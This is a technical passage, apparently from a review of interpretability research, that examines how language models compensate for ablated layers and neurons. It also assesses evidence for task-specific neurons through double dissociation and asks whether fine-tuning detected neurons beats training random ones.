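Deactivation can also make a neuron look unimportant when the model normally uses it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this for whole layers of the language model Chinchilla 7B. They gave it 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named person plays. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts, and measured how far the logit of the model's preferred answer fell.

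They compared this total effect with the layer's direct effect, in which every later layer keeps its original output. For most layers, the total effect was smaller. They had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When they removed one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. For example, removing a layer that directly contributed 2 to the logit would lower it by only about 0.6.

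Chinchilla 7B compensates for removed components even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off parts of a network at random during training. Earlier researchers had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout. McGrath and colleagues warn that a weak effect from removing a component doesn't show that the component is unimportant. They even suggest that models are more likely to compensate for the more important components.

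Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

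Part of this repair comes from the normalisation just before the logits and requires no change in later attention or feed-forward layers. The normalisation divides the final vector by its size. Removing a head usually makes that vector smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, a head in the last layer supplies 1 of it, and removing the head reduces the vector's size by 5 per cent. The remaining 9 becomes 9/0.95, or 9.47, so the logit falls by 0.53 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from a few feed-forward neurons, different ones for different prompts, that normally cancel some of what earlier components wrote.

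The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, replacing its activations with zeros always reduced the size of the final vector. Replacing them with means did so 98.75 per cent of the time, and replacing them with activations from other text did so 90.66 per cent of the time. Zeros can therefore either exaggerate damage through spoofing or hide it through normalisation.

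Some of this compensation may be part of how models normally work. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, studied seven families of open models with all their components intact. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. It developed during pretraining and occurred on nearly every token.

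Patrawala and colleagues also intervened on layers and found that the next layer adjusts how strongly it corrects the previous layer's output. If it normally cancels 30 per cent of a contribution, removing a contribution of 1 changes the total by only 0.7, because the correction disappears too.

None of these three studies removed single feed-forward neurons, so it is uncertain how much models compensate for losing one. If a model does the task just as well without a neuron, it doesn't need that neuron, even if other parts of the model are compensating for the loss. But the neuron may still play a part in how the intact model does the task.

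Gradient scores can have the same problem. If later layers offset most of a neuron's contribution, its score will also be low, and it may never become a candidate for deactivation.

Switching off many neurons together reduces the problem, because some of the neurons that would have compensated may also be off. Researchers can also compare total and direct effects, as McGrath and colleagues did. A feed-forward neuron's direct effect is easy to calculate from its activation, its outgoing weights and the weights that produce the right token's logit, with the normalisation held fixed. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. However, a small direct effect is not evidence that a neuron contributes nothing, especially in the early layers. In Chinchilla 7B, removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, because early layers influence the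 answer mainly through later layers.

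## Specificity: do other tasks need the same neurons?

To tell whether a task's neurons are specific to it, researchers have to deactivate them and test the model on other tasks too, as with neuron B in the opening example. They also have to deactivate the other tasks' neurons and test the model on the first task.

### Double dissociation

The standard for this comparison comes from neuropsychology, the study of how brain damage affects abilities. Damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere can severely impair language and leave formal reasoning intact. If other damage does the reverse, the two abilities are doubly dissociated. For two tasks in a language model, this takes two results:

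- Deactivating task A's neurons harms A and leaves performance on B about as good as before.
- Deactivating task B's neurons harms B and leaves performance on A about as good as before.

Deactivating a set of neurons may harm one task and spare another only because the first task is easier to disrupt. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of a set of logic puzzles, most of them by a narrow margin, and answers 98 per cent of a set of spelling questions correctly by a wide margin. Deactivating neurons that both tasks use equally could lower the scores to 45 and 97 per cent, which would make the neurons look specific to the puzzles. But if the tasks differed only in how easily they are disrupted, every intervention would harm the puzzles more. Finding a second set of neurons whose deactivation harms spelling and spares the puzzles rules this explanation out.

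A double dissociation applies only to the chosen neurons. Two tasks could share most of the neurons they need and still pass the test if each list contains only the few that are not shared. The scores on both tasks must also be able to fall. If the model is already at chance on B, a steady score on B after A's neurons are deactivated is no evidence that B doesn't need them.

Gradient scores can't replace this test. A neuron's score on A's data comes from A's loss alone, so it carries no information about B. Comparing the neuron's scores on both tasks can mislead, because the scores also depend on how confident the model is. In the saturation example, a neuron that adds 3 to the right label's logit scores 0.054 when that logit is 4. On another task where the model is undecided and the logit is 0, a neuron that adds the same 3 scores 1.5. That score is 28 times as high, but removing the neuron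 would raise the loss only 8 times as much on the second task as on the first.

### When inhibition harms every task

Song, He and colleagues (2024), in *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, defined task-specific neurons as those with a significant impact on one task and minimal impact on others. They tested this definition in Llama-2-7b-chat, a version of Llama-2-7b trained for conversation. One of their eight tasks was answering questions about a passage. Four were classifying the sentiment of tweets, the emotion in tweets, the topic of news articles and the content of legal sentences. The other three were judging clarifying questions, cause and effect, and pairs of medical questions.

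Each prompt contained an instruction, five solved examples and special tokens (markers that separate the parts of a prompt or conversation). To see which parts mattered most, the researchers added random noise to one token at a time in each feed-forward layer. Noise on the special tokens lowered the probability of the right answer most, so they computed a loss only for the prediction of special tokens and took its gradient with respect to each neuron's gate weights. The task's list consisted of the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest gradients, about 17,600.

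This choice of tokens may reduce specificity. The prompts for all eight tasks contain such markers, and the model could use them the same way in each, for example to recognise that an answer should come next. Noise on the markers would then greatly reduce performance on every task, even if they carried no task-specific information.

To inhibit the neurons, Song and colleagues multiplied their activations by 0 or 0.05, choosing the better value for each task. The table shows average accuracy over the eight tasks. For each list of neurons, "other tasks" means the seven tasks it did not come from.

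| Neurons inhibited | Target task | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 |
| Random | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Largest gradients at all tokens | 36.1 | 39.8 |
| Largest gradients at special tokens | 13.8 | 26.8 |

Deactivating the neurons costs other tasks 30 points, more than half of their accuracy, though the paper describes this effect as minimal. The target task loses 43 points, only 1.4 times as much. Selecting neurons with special tokens instead of all tokens increases the damage to both the target and the other tasks.

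Song and colleagues combine the two columns into one score:

$$(\text{base} - \text{target}) - \left|\text{base} - \text{others}\right|$$

The paper reports 14.0 for its method, but the printed averages give 43.0 − 30.0 = 13.0. The method still beats plain gradients, which score 3.7. A more serious weakness of the score is that a set of neurons that lowered performance on the target task by 13 points and left the other tasks untouched would also score 13.0, even though it would fit the definition of task-specific neurons far better.

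Results also differ widely between pairs of tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table is part of the paper's cross-task matrix. Each cell shows accuracy on the column's task after inhibiting the neurons for the row's task, as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Neurons inhibited | Questions on a passage | Sentiment | Emotion | Cause and effect | Medical matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
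| Questions on a passage | 2 | 18 | 32 | 73 | 101 |
| Sentiment | 24 | 5 | 12 | 36 | 62 |
| Emotion | 22 | 12 | 6 | 57 | 84 |
| Cause and effect | 81 | 34 | 61 | 66 | 69 |
| Medical matching | 115 | 36 | 104 | 64 | 58 |

Deactivating either the sentiment neurons or the emotion neurons nearly destroys performance on both tasks, so the test does not separate them. Performance on cause and effect drops more when the sentiment neurons are deactivated than when its own are. In the full matrix, three of the eight lists of neurons (cause and effect, medical matching and legal sentences) harm some other task more than their own when deactivated. Leng and Xiong's matrices appear to show more task-specific effects, but they compare only tasks of the same type.

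Only two of the 28 task pairs come close to a double dissociation, if we require each task to keep at least 80 per cent of its accuracy when the other's neurons are inhibited. These are medical matching with questions on a passage, and medical matching with emotion. However, medical matching has two possible answers, and the model scores only 47.7 per cent on it with all its neurons working. The model seems to be guessing, so its steady score may show only that it still produces one of the two labels.

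Much of the harm probably also comes from the model failing to answer in the required form. Inhibiting the sentiment neurons reduces accuracy on sentiment to 3.3 per cent, far below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing between two labels. In one of the paper's examples, the model responds to a tweet with a passage about pop stars instead of a label. Its general language ability seems intact, because perplexity on ordinary instructions stays between 3.34 and 3.68, compared with 3.48 before inhibition. Many of these neurons may therefore help the model give the required kind of answer rather than judge sentiment.

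If these neurons hold the model's ability to do a task, amplifying them might improve its accuracy on that task. Song and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by 1.5 or 2. Accuracy rose on five tasks, by 5.1 points on cause and effect and by 0.3 to 2.5 points on the other four, and fell by 2.8 to 7.0 points on the remaining three. The paper reports an average target accuracy of 54.0 per cent, although the eight results it prints average 55.9. Both figures are below the original 56.8. Amplifying random neurons gave 55.5.

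### Neurons specific to a kind of task

A much larger experiment, which Han and colleagues published in August 2026, found clearer separation, but between groups of tasks. They divided 46 tasks into four domains, based on networks that neuroscientists have identified in the human brain:

- *Language* (8 tasks), such as agreement between subject and verb.
- *Formal reasoning* (20), covering arithmetic, logic and short computer programs.
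- *Physical reasoning* (9), such as whether an object will float.
- *Social reasoning* (9), such as how somebody feels after losing a competition.

The researchers used six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They scored feed-forward neurons by attribution patching at the last token of the prompt and kept the 0.1 per cent with the highest positive scores, which came to 1,311 to 2,523 neurons per task, depending on the model. They included a task for a model only if it answered both prompts correctly in at least 60 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 25 per cent. This requirement avoids the problem with medical matching.

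The lists for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average, and those for tasks in different domains by 3.0 per cent. Random lists of this size would overlap by only 0.05 per cent, so tasks in different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance. An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that about 23 per cent of each list also appears on the other, so even within a domain most of the selected neurons differ from task to task. Sorting the tasks into four groups by overlap alone largely reproduced the four domains.

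Overlap doesn't show whether a task needs the shared neurons, so Han and colleagues also took one task's neurons, ran the model on a second task, and replaced those neurons' activations with their values on the second task's contrasting prompt. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were not. The difference held in each of the six models.

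The table gives the results by domain. The last two columns cover both directions that a double dissociation requires.

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Own tasks, own domain's neurons replaced | Other domains' tasks, this domain's neurons replaced | Own tasks, other domains' neurons replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | −20.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
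| Formal reasoning | 14.2 | 3.1 | −32.0 | −3.0 | −1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7 | 4.7 | −16.0 | −4.1 | −4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6 | 3.0 | −7.9 | −2.0 | −3.7 |

Language was the most separate domain and social reasoning the least. For social reasoning, the difference between its own and other neurons was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The overall averages also depend heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain task pairs. If the four domains counted equally, the average fall within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, and the gap would still be large.

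These results suggest that the neurons are specific to a domain rather than to a single task. Replacing one formal task's neurons lowered accuracy on the other formal tasks by 32 points on average. If the neurons listed for addition mattered only for addition, replacing them would not affect multiplication or code. Han and colleagues left out the effect of a task's own neurons on that same task, so we can't tell from their averages whether a task depends more on its own neurons than on a related task's.

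Near-duplicate tasks may account for some of the sharing. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a determiner agrees with its noun. One uses regular nouns, one uses irregular nouns, and one puts an adjective between the determiner and the noun. Eight of the formal tasks are addition, subtraction, multiplication or division with two or three numbers, written in digits or in words. The domain averages combine pairs of similar tasks with more distant pairs, such as arithmetic and code. However, Han and colleagues report that arithmetic and code share more neurons with each other than with tasks outside the domain.

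The intervention could also miss neurons that several domains need, because replacing an activation changes nothing if the activation is the same on both prompts. Setting these neurons to zero would show that the domains need them.

Han and colleagues tested setting the neurons to zero in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Zeroing the language neurons lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and by 0.7 on tasks in other domains. The corresponding drops were 6.2 and 0.7 for formal reasoning, 3.7 and 0.6 for physical reasoning, and 1.5 and 0.6 for social reasoning. The neurons therefore still matter more within their own domain, but accuracy depends on them much less than the main results suggest. Those results use values from the contrasting prompt, which push the model towards the wrong answer, whereas zeroing only removes a neuron's contribution.

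Even this check covers only the neurons that attribution patching selects, and the lists may omit many neurons that all 46 tasks rely on. The results show that models contain some neurons specific to a domain, but not how much those neurons contribute to any task.

The length of the lists matters too. The next table shows how far accuracy fell in Qwen2.5-32B as the researchers replaced more neurons.

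| Share of neurons replaced | Tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | −15.0 | −1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | −18.3 | −2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | −29.0 | −6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | −43.0 | −16.6 | 2.6 |

The neurons are far less selective at 5 per cent, the share that Song and colleagues inhibited, than at 0.1 per cent. Long lists may therefore explain part of the damage their method did to other tasks. The ratio of 2.6 is still higher than their 1.4, and the two studies also differ in models, scores and interventions. Leng and Xiong's lists are even longer, at 10 per cent.

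### Where the separation is weaker

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found more mixed results on some of the same tasks. They compared tasks about the form of language, such as agreement and plurals, with tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city or tracking which box holds an apple. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they looked for each task's circuit, the smallest set of connections that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when contrasting values replace those on all other connections.

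The median overlap between circuits was 15 per cent for two tasks about the form of language, 11 per cent for a form task and a use task, and 11 per cent for two use tasks. If models handled form separately, the first figure should be much higher than the second. Only a few groups of tasks had unusually high overlap. The circuits for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country overlapped by 43 per cent, but these are almost the same task. In Llama-3 8B, the circuits for arithmetic and for choosing a later year did not overlap especially much, although both tasks involve numbers.

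Hanna and colleagues then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task. They measured

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\varnothing}{m - m_\varnothing}$$

where $m$ is the full model's performance, $m_C$ is performance with only the circuit left intact, and $m_\varnothing$ is performance with contrasting values everywhere. A circuit that does the task as well as the full model scores 1. The median was 0.11 between two form tasks and 0.14 between two use tasks. Between a form task and a use task it was 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which circuit the researchers tested on which task.

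The two kinds of task separate on this measure, but even the higher scores are low. If the full model favors the right answer by 0.8, and using contrasting values everywhere makes it favor the wrong one by 0.8, then a circuit with a score of 0.11 still favors the wrong answer by 0.62. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could do them, all the form tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or of neurons, the researchers' term for single numbers in the components' outputs.

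This test measures only what a circuit can do alone, so it can't establish a double dissociation. If task B needs all of task A's circuit plus a few connections of its own, A's circuit alone would fail at B, but removing it would still ruin the model's performance on B.

Han and colleagues argue that language use is too broad a category because it combines kinds of reasoning that rely on different networks in the brain. That could explain the low overlap between use tasks, but not between form tasks, where their study found 9.9 per cent overlap within the domain and 1.0 per cent across domains. The choice of unit may explain more, because Hanna and colleagues mainly studied connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, and every circuit included every feed-forward block. Two tasks can use the same connection between blocks while depending on different neurons inside them.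 The circuits were also larger, with about 0.7 to 3 per cent of the model's connections, and the models were smaller.

AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) chose neurons by activation instead of gradients. Using a method from brain imaging, they selected the neurons whose activations differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. According to Hanna and colleagues, setting these neurons to zero harmed the model's performance, which AlKhamissi and colleagues took as evidence of a language network. Han and colleagues describe the results of extending this approach to reasoning as mixed.

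Hanna and colleagues also question the result for language. Some neurons have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, so they can show large differences between almost any two kinds of text. Models depend so heavily on these neurons that even storing their values less precisely can ruin performance. The selected neurons may therefore include outliers that the model needs for everything. To rule this out, researchers would have to check that the model can still do tasks unrelated to language when the same neurons are deactivated.

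### Labels, format and vocabulary

Even a clean double dissociation may not show that two abilities depend on different neurons, because the tasks used to test them usually differ in other ways too. A sentiment task might use film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", while a medical task uses patients' questions with "yes" or "no" answers. Deactivating neurons that raise the logit of "positive", or that respond to words about films, would then harm the sentiment task and spare the medical one, even if those neurons had no role in assessing sentiment.

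In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example of a neuron that closely resembles a grammatical rule without following it. They applied integrated gradients to BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using sentences where the determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") has to agree with a noun. The method picked out one neuron for the plural determiners and another for the singular ones. It picked out the plural neuron for every pair of a plural determiner and a noun, and never for a singular pair.

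Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely before plural nouns. This included words that weren't used in the search, such as "both" and "several", which suggests that the neuron represents the plural in general. But "scattered" also became less likely, although it is as grammatical in "scattered rioting" as in "scattered showers" and only occurs more often with plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons track which words tend to occur together. An agreement test alone couldn't have shown this, because frequent combinations are usually also the grammatical ones.

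Suppressing the neurons also had little effect on the model's choices, lowering accuracy by 2.0 to 5.2 points across four agreement tests. Probabilities shifted, but the rest of the model usually still chose the right word.

Niu and colleagues also found that neurons for grammar and neurons for facts are similarly few and lie in the same top layers. They suggest that the model may use the same mechanism for both. But neurons in the same layer can still be specific to different tasks. Han and colleagues found neurons for all four of their domains concentrated in the same middle and late layers, with little overlap between domains.

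Vocabulary is a serious alternative explanation for those domains, because physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people. Han and colleagues tried to rule it out by repeating the analysis on GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters. If related words were enough to produce the four domains, the domains should appear in GPT-2 Small too. The model answered both versions of a language problem correctly 77 per cent of the time, but did so for only 3 to 9 per cent of problems in the reasoning domains, because it mostly gave the same answer to both versions.

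GPT-2's neurons grouped only weakly by domain. Tasks in the same domain had 2.7 times as much neuron overlap as tasks in different domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Most of GPT-2's higher overlap within domains came from the language tasks, and without them the ratio fell to 1.6, at the edge of statistical significance. But GPT-2 is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models and probably represents the meanings of words less finely, so the comparison can't fully separate the ability to solve the problems from a better grasp of their vocabulary.

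As a second control, Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by four measures of prompt similarity and compared each grouping with the four domains, using an index where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance. Grouping by shared neurons scored 0.78. Grouping by prompt similarity scored 0.39 using a model trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, 0.36 using averaged word vectors, 0.12 using shared words, and 0.04 using Qwen2.5-32B's input embeddings.

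Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after they adjusted for each measure. The adjusted effect was 0.14 for the sentence model, which captures meaning best, and 0.38 to 0.47 for the other measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain only part of the pattern.

These controls compare prompts, so they don't account for the form of the answers. All the basic arithmetic tasks require a number as the answer, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template, with two solved examples followed by a one-word property such as "floats". Neurons that help the model follow this template would look like neurons for physical reasoning. Three of the social tasks also use two solved examples. If these three shared more neurons with the physical tasks than the other social tasks did, format would be a likely reason.

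Researchers can separate these explanations by changing one feature of a task at a time.

| Possible cause | What the neurons would do | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | Raise the logit of "positive" or "negative" regardless of the text | Rename the labels and deactivate the same neurons |
| Answer format | Make the model answer with a single label | Try another task in the same format, and the same task in another format |
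| Topic vocabulary | Respond to words such as "plot" and "actor" | Ask two questions about the same texts, such as whether a review is favourable and whether the film is a comedy |

For instance, suppose deactivating a set of neurons lowers a model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of reviews from 90 to 65 per cent when the labels are "positive" and "negative", but only from 88 to 86 per cent when they are "A" and "B". Most of the drop then comes from the label words. If accuracy falls by about 25 points with either pair of labels, but the model can still sort the same reviews into comedies and dramas, the neurons are more likely to contribute to judging sentiment.

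Onami and colleagues' results after removing the shared neurons come closest to passing the format test for single tasks, because other multiple-choice tasks were largely unaffected. But those tasks also differed in subject, and the law questions came from different countries. The neurons could be specific to a subject's vocabulary, or even to a language, rather than to the task of answering questions about the subject.

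## Fine-tuning only the detected neurons

Selective fine-tuning tests whether the detected neurons are sufficient for learning the task. They count as sufficient if training them alone improves performance almost as much as training the whole model.

The detected neurons are sufficient only together with the rest of the model, which is frozen but still runs. The attention blocks still carry information between tokens, and the other neurons still contribute what they did before.

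Successful fine-tuning of only the detected neurons is weak evidence of what they did before, because training can give them a new role. Suppose a neuron responds to commas and has no effect on how the model classifies a review. Training can make it useful for the task by changing its incoming weights so that it responds to words of praise, and its outgoing weights so that it raises the logit for "favourable".

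### Detected neurons against random ones

Leng and Xiong trained the top 10 per cent of neurons for each of their twelve tasks, and an equal number of random neurons for comparison. The last column of the table gives the scores of the models they fine-tuned on a mixture of tasks for the deactivation experiment.

| Model and type of task | Before training | Random neurons trained | Task's neurons trained | Fine-tuned on a mixture |
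|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 53.3 | 54.8 | 83.2 | 87.7 |
| Llama-2-7b, generation | 19.8 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 45.6 |
| Bloom-7b1, classification | 53.6 | 55.0 | 81.2 | 85.7 |
| Bloom-7b1, generation | 19.4 | 21.0 | 34.2 | 43.5 |

Training only the detected neurons achieved about 87 per cent of the gain from the mixture in classification and 61 to 67 per cent in generation. Training random neurons achieved 4 to 10 per cent, and did worse than training the detected neurons on every dataset in both models.

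The result for random neurons is strangely poor. In Llama-2-7b, 10 per cent of the neurons have about 290 million incoming and outgoing weights, or 430 million with the gate weights. After training on QQP, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, accuracy rose only from 42.1 to 45.6 per cent. Always giving the more common of the two labels would score at least 50 per cent. On MNLI, which has three labels, accuracy fell from 35.3 to 34.7 per cent, which is close to chance. The model apparently did not even learn which label is more common. This suggests that the training barely changed the model's behaviour, not that 290 million weights are too few to learn the task.

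The appendix also reports how training each task's neurons affects the other tasks of the same type. Each task generally did best when its own neurons had been trained. However, the paper does not say which data it used to train each set. If each set was trained on its own task's data, the result may only mean that training on sentiment data improves sentiment performance more than training on paraphrase data does. To test whether the choice of neurons matters, researchers would have to train both the sentiment neurons and the paraphrase neurons on sentiment data and compare the results.

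### High scorers learn faster by construction

Because a high first-order score implies a large gradient on a neuron's outgoing weights, relative to their length, fine-tuning tends to change high scorers more. For a small learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on a set of weights $S$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx -\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to weight *i*.

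Suppose a model has 100 neurons with one trainable weight each. The ten highest-scoring neurons have gradients of size 3, and the other 90 have gradients of size 0.5. With learning rate η, training the top ten lowers the loss by 90η in the first step. A random ten contains, on average, one high-scoring neuron and nine others, so training it lowers the loss by (9 + 2.25)η = 11.25η, an eighth as much. The random ten could make up the difference with a learning rate eight times as high, or with more steps.

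Adam, an optimiser widely used to train language models, reduces this advantage. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so early in training the loss falls roughly in proportion to the sum of the gradients' sizes instead of the sum of their squares. In the example, the top ten would still learn four times as fast, because their gradients' sizes sum to 30 against 7.5.

Real high-scoring neurons may have a smaller advantage, because gradients from different tokens can cancel out during training, unlike absolute scores. But if both sets are trained with the same learning rate and number of steps, the detected neurons probably start with an advantage that doesn't depend on what they did before training. Leng and Xiong don't report their learning rates or whether they chose one separately for each set.

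### Random weights can learn the same tasks

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, did choose learning rates separately. They trained a random selection of a model's weights, froze the rest, and compared this with full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and, for each chosen weight matrix, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. The table shows accuracy for Llama-2-7b on four tasks: classifying sentiment (SST-2), deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and identifying cause and effect (COPA).

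| Task | All weights | LoRA | Random 1% of weights | Random 0.001% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| WiC | 71.9 | 72.7 | 72.1 | 71.7 |
| RTE | 85.9 | 86.5 | 85.4 | 83.0 |
| COPA | 87.0 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

The last column corresponds to about 67,000 weights. Even LoRA, in the configuration they used, trains about 4.2 million in this model.

Xu and Zhang's results on SST-2 can be roughly compared with those of Leng and Xiong, who also used Llama-2-7b. When Leng and Xiong trained random neurons with at least 290 million weights, accuracy was 80.3 per cent, and when they trained the detected neurons, it was 87.8 per cent. Xu and Zhang reached 95.5 per cent by training 67,000 random weights. The prompts, training examples and test samples may differ, but that is unlikely to explain why training over 4,000 times as many random weights gave much lower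 accuracy.

The learning rate probably explains more. For SST-2, the best learning rate was 0.000001 when training all the weights, 0.0001 when training 1 per cent of them and 0.05 when training 0.001 per cent. Xu and Zhang note that earlier research usually treated random selection as a weak baseline. They found it performed poorly at the small learning rates that suit full fine-tuning, mainly because the model had not finished learning. Longer training at a small rate steadily improved accuracy.

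They explain the need for higher learning rates with a simplified linear model. If only a share *p* of the model's weights can change, the curvature of the loss falls to roughly *p* times its original value. The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the curvature, so it rises by a factor of about 1/*p*, or about ten when 10 per cent of the weights are trained. The trained weights also have to move further to reach a good solution, since the easier solutions may require changes to frozen weights.

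Xu and Zhang's method differs from neuron training in two important ways. In the language models, they trained weights only in the attention blocks, and they usually chose scattered weights instead of whole neurons. To test the second difference, they trained whole columns of weights in three OPT models. Training 10 per cent of the weights this way gave average scores of 62.9, 70.5 and 74.9 on eleven tasks, close to the 62.4, 70.2 and 75.8 from full fine-tuning. When they trained fewer weights, columns did worse than scattered weights. They tested feed-forward layers only in an image model, where training 1 per cent of the weights came within 0.2 points of full fine-tuning on all five tasks.

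In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained only the outgoing weights of a random 10 per cent of feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, to prepare for an experiment on removing knowledge. They used about 400 questions and answers on fictitious authors, and chose 10 per cent because the models learned about as well this way as when all their parameters were trained. Leng and Xiong's random control was similar but had the opposite result. Learning facts about invented authors may differ from learning to judge paraphrases, but Lee and Hwang's result shows that a model can learn a substantial amount through random feed-forward neurons.

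Training a very small random selection of weights is not always enough. When Xu and Zhang trained OPT-1.3b on all 27,300 examples of a reading task instead of 1,000, accuracy was 81.2 per cent with all weights trained, 80.1 with a random 0.1 per cent and 72.2 with a random 0.001 per cent. A larger training set contains more to learn, so more weights have to be trained.

These results don't rule out a real advantage for detected neurons. To test for one, researchers would need to choose the best learning rate for each set on separate validation data and train each set until performance stops improving. If the detected neurons still did better, faster learning alone could not explain the difference. If the random neurons caught up, the score would still be useful for saving training time, but fine-tuning the detected neurons would not be the only way to reach that performance.

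### Varying the number and the overlap

Leng and Xiong also trained one model on three tasks at once, using the combined list of neurons for those tasks. Performance on the training tasks peaked when each task's list contained 70 per cent of neurons for classification tasks and 50 per cent for generation tasks, then declined as the lists grew. They suspected that the tasks interfered with each other by changing the same weights in conflicting ways. When they trained a separate model for each task, performance kept rising with the share of neurons, which supports this explanation. Training 10 per cent of the neurons therefore gives most of the gain, though the best result requires more.

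To test whether overlap between tasks' neurons helps a model generalise, the researchers fixed the number of neurons they trained and varied how many of those had also been detected for the test tasks, which were not used in training. For classification, they trained on product reviews, QQP and MNLI, then tested on SST-2, Paws and GPTNLI. The first column of results shows the average scores on the test tasks before fine-tuning.

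| Training tasks, test tasks | Share of neurons trained | Before training | 10% overlap | 100% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, classification | 10% | 52.4 | 80.2 | 82.2 |
| Classification, classification | 50% | 52.4 | 81.8 | 83.6 |
| Generation, generation | 10% | 15.3 | 31.6 | 33.1 |
| Generation, generation | 50% | 15.3 | 32.3 | 35.1 |
| Generation, classification | 10% | 52.4 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
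| Generation, classification | 50% | 52.4 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

Performance rose with overlap in all three combinations, and overlap sometimes mattered more than the number of neurons. In classification, training 10 per cent of the neurons with 70 per cent overlap gave 82.0, while training 30 per cent with 10 per cent overlap gave 81.4. But the effect was small. In the first row, going from 10 to 100 per cent overlap added 2.0 points, whereas training with 10 per cent overlap had already added 27.8.

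It isn't clear where the neurons outside the test tasks' lists came from. The appendix describes drawing some neurons from the test task's set and the others from "all remaining neurons", which could mean two things:

- *The rest of the model.* A set with 10 per cent overlap would then be much like a random set, because the test tasks' combined lists contain at least 10 per cent of all neurons. Training it on other tasks brought the test tasks to 80.2. In the main experiment, training random neurons directly on those same test tasks brought them only to 54.3. It would be hard to explain both results unless the training settings differed, and random neurons would clearly be able to learn.
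- *The neurons detected for the training tasks.* These score high on the training data, so it would be no surprise that they learn well. The experiment would then contain no random neurons and could not support the random control.

On the first reading, raising the overlap also replaces low-scoring neurons with high-scoring ones. Performance might then improve because these neurons learn faster on any task, not because the tasks share knowledge.

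In the last two rows of the table, the model was trained to generate science questions, turn data into text and summarise news, yet its performance on sentiment, paraphrase and inference rose by about 26 points. None of the training tasks involved those labels. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to follow the instructions and answer in the expected form, and the frozen part of the model may already have been able to compare sentences. The neurons that suffice for this kind of learning may have nothing to do with paraphrase or sentiment.

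Leng and Xiong report another link between neurons and generalisation. They fully fine-tuned six models, three on single classification tasks and three on single generation tasks. For each test task, they measured how similar its neurons' weights were to those of the training task's neurons, and compared this similarity with the model's performance. The Pearson correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.97, but task type alone may explain them. On classification tests, models trained on classification may have both higher similarity and better performance than models trained on generation, and the reverse may hold on generation tests. The Spearman correlations, which use only rank order, fit this explanation. If similarity and performance both ranked the same group of three models above the other, and the order within each group were random, the expected Spearman correlation would be 0.77, and the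 reported values range from 0.71 to 0.83.

### Learning tasks one after another

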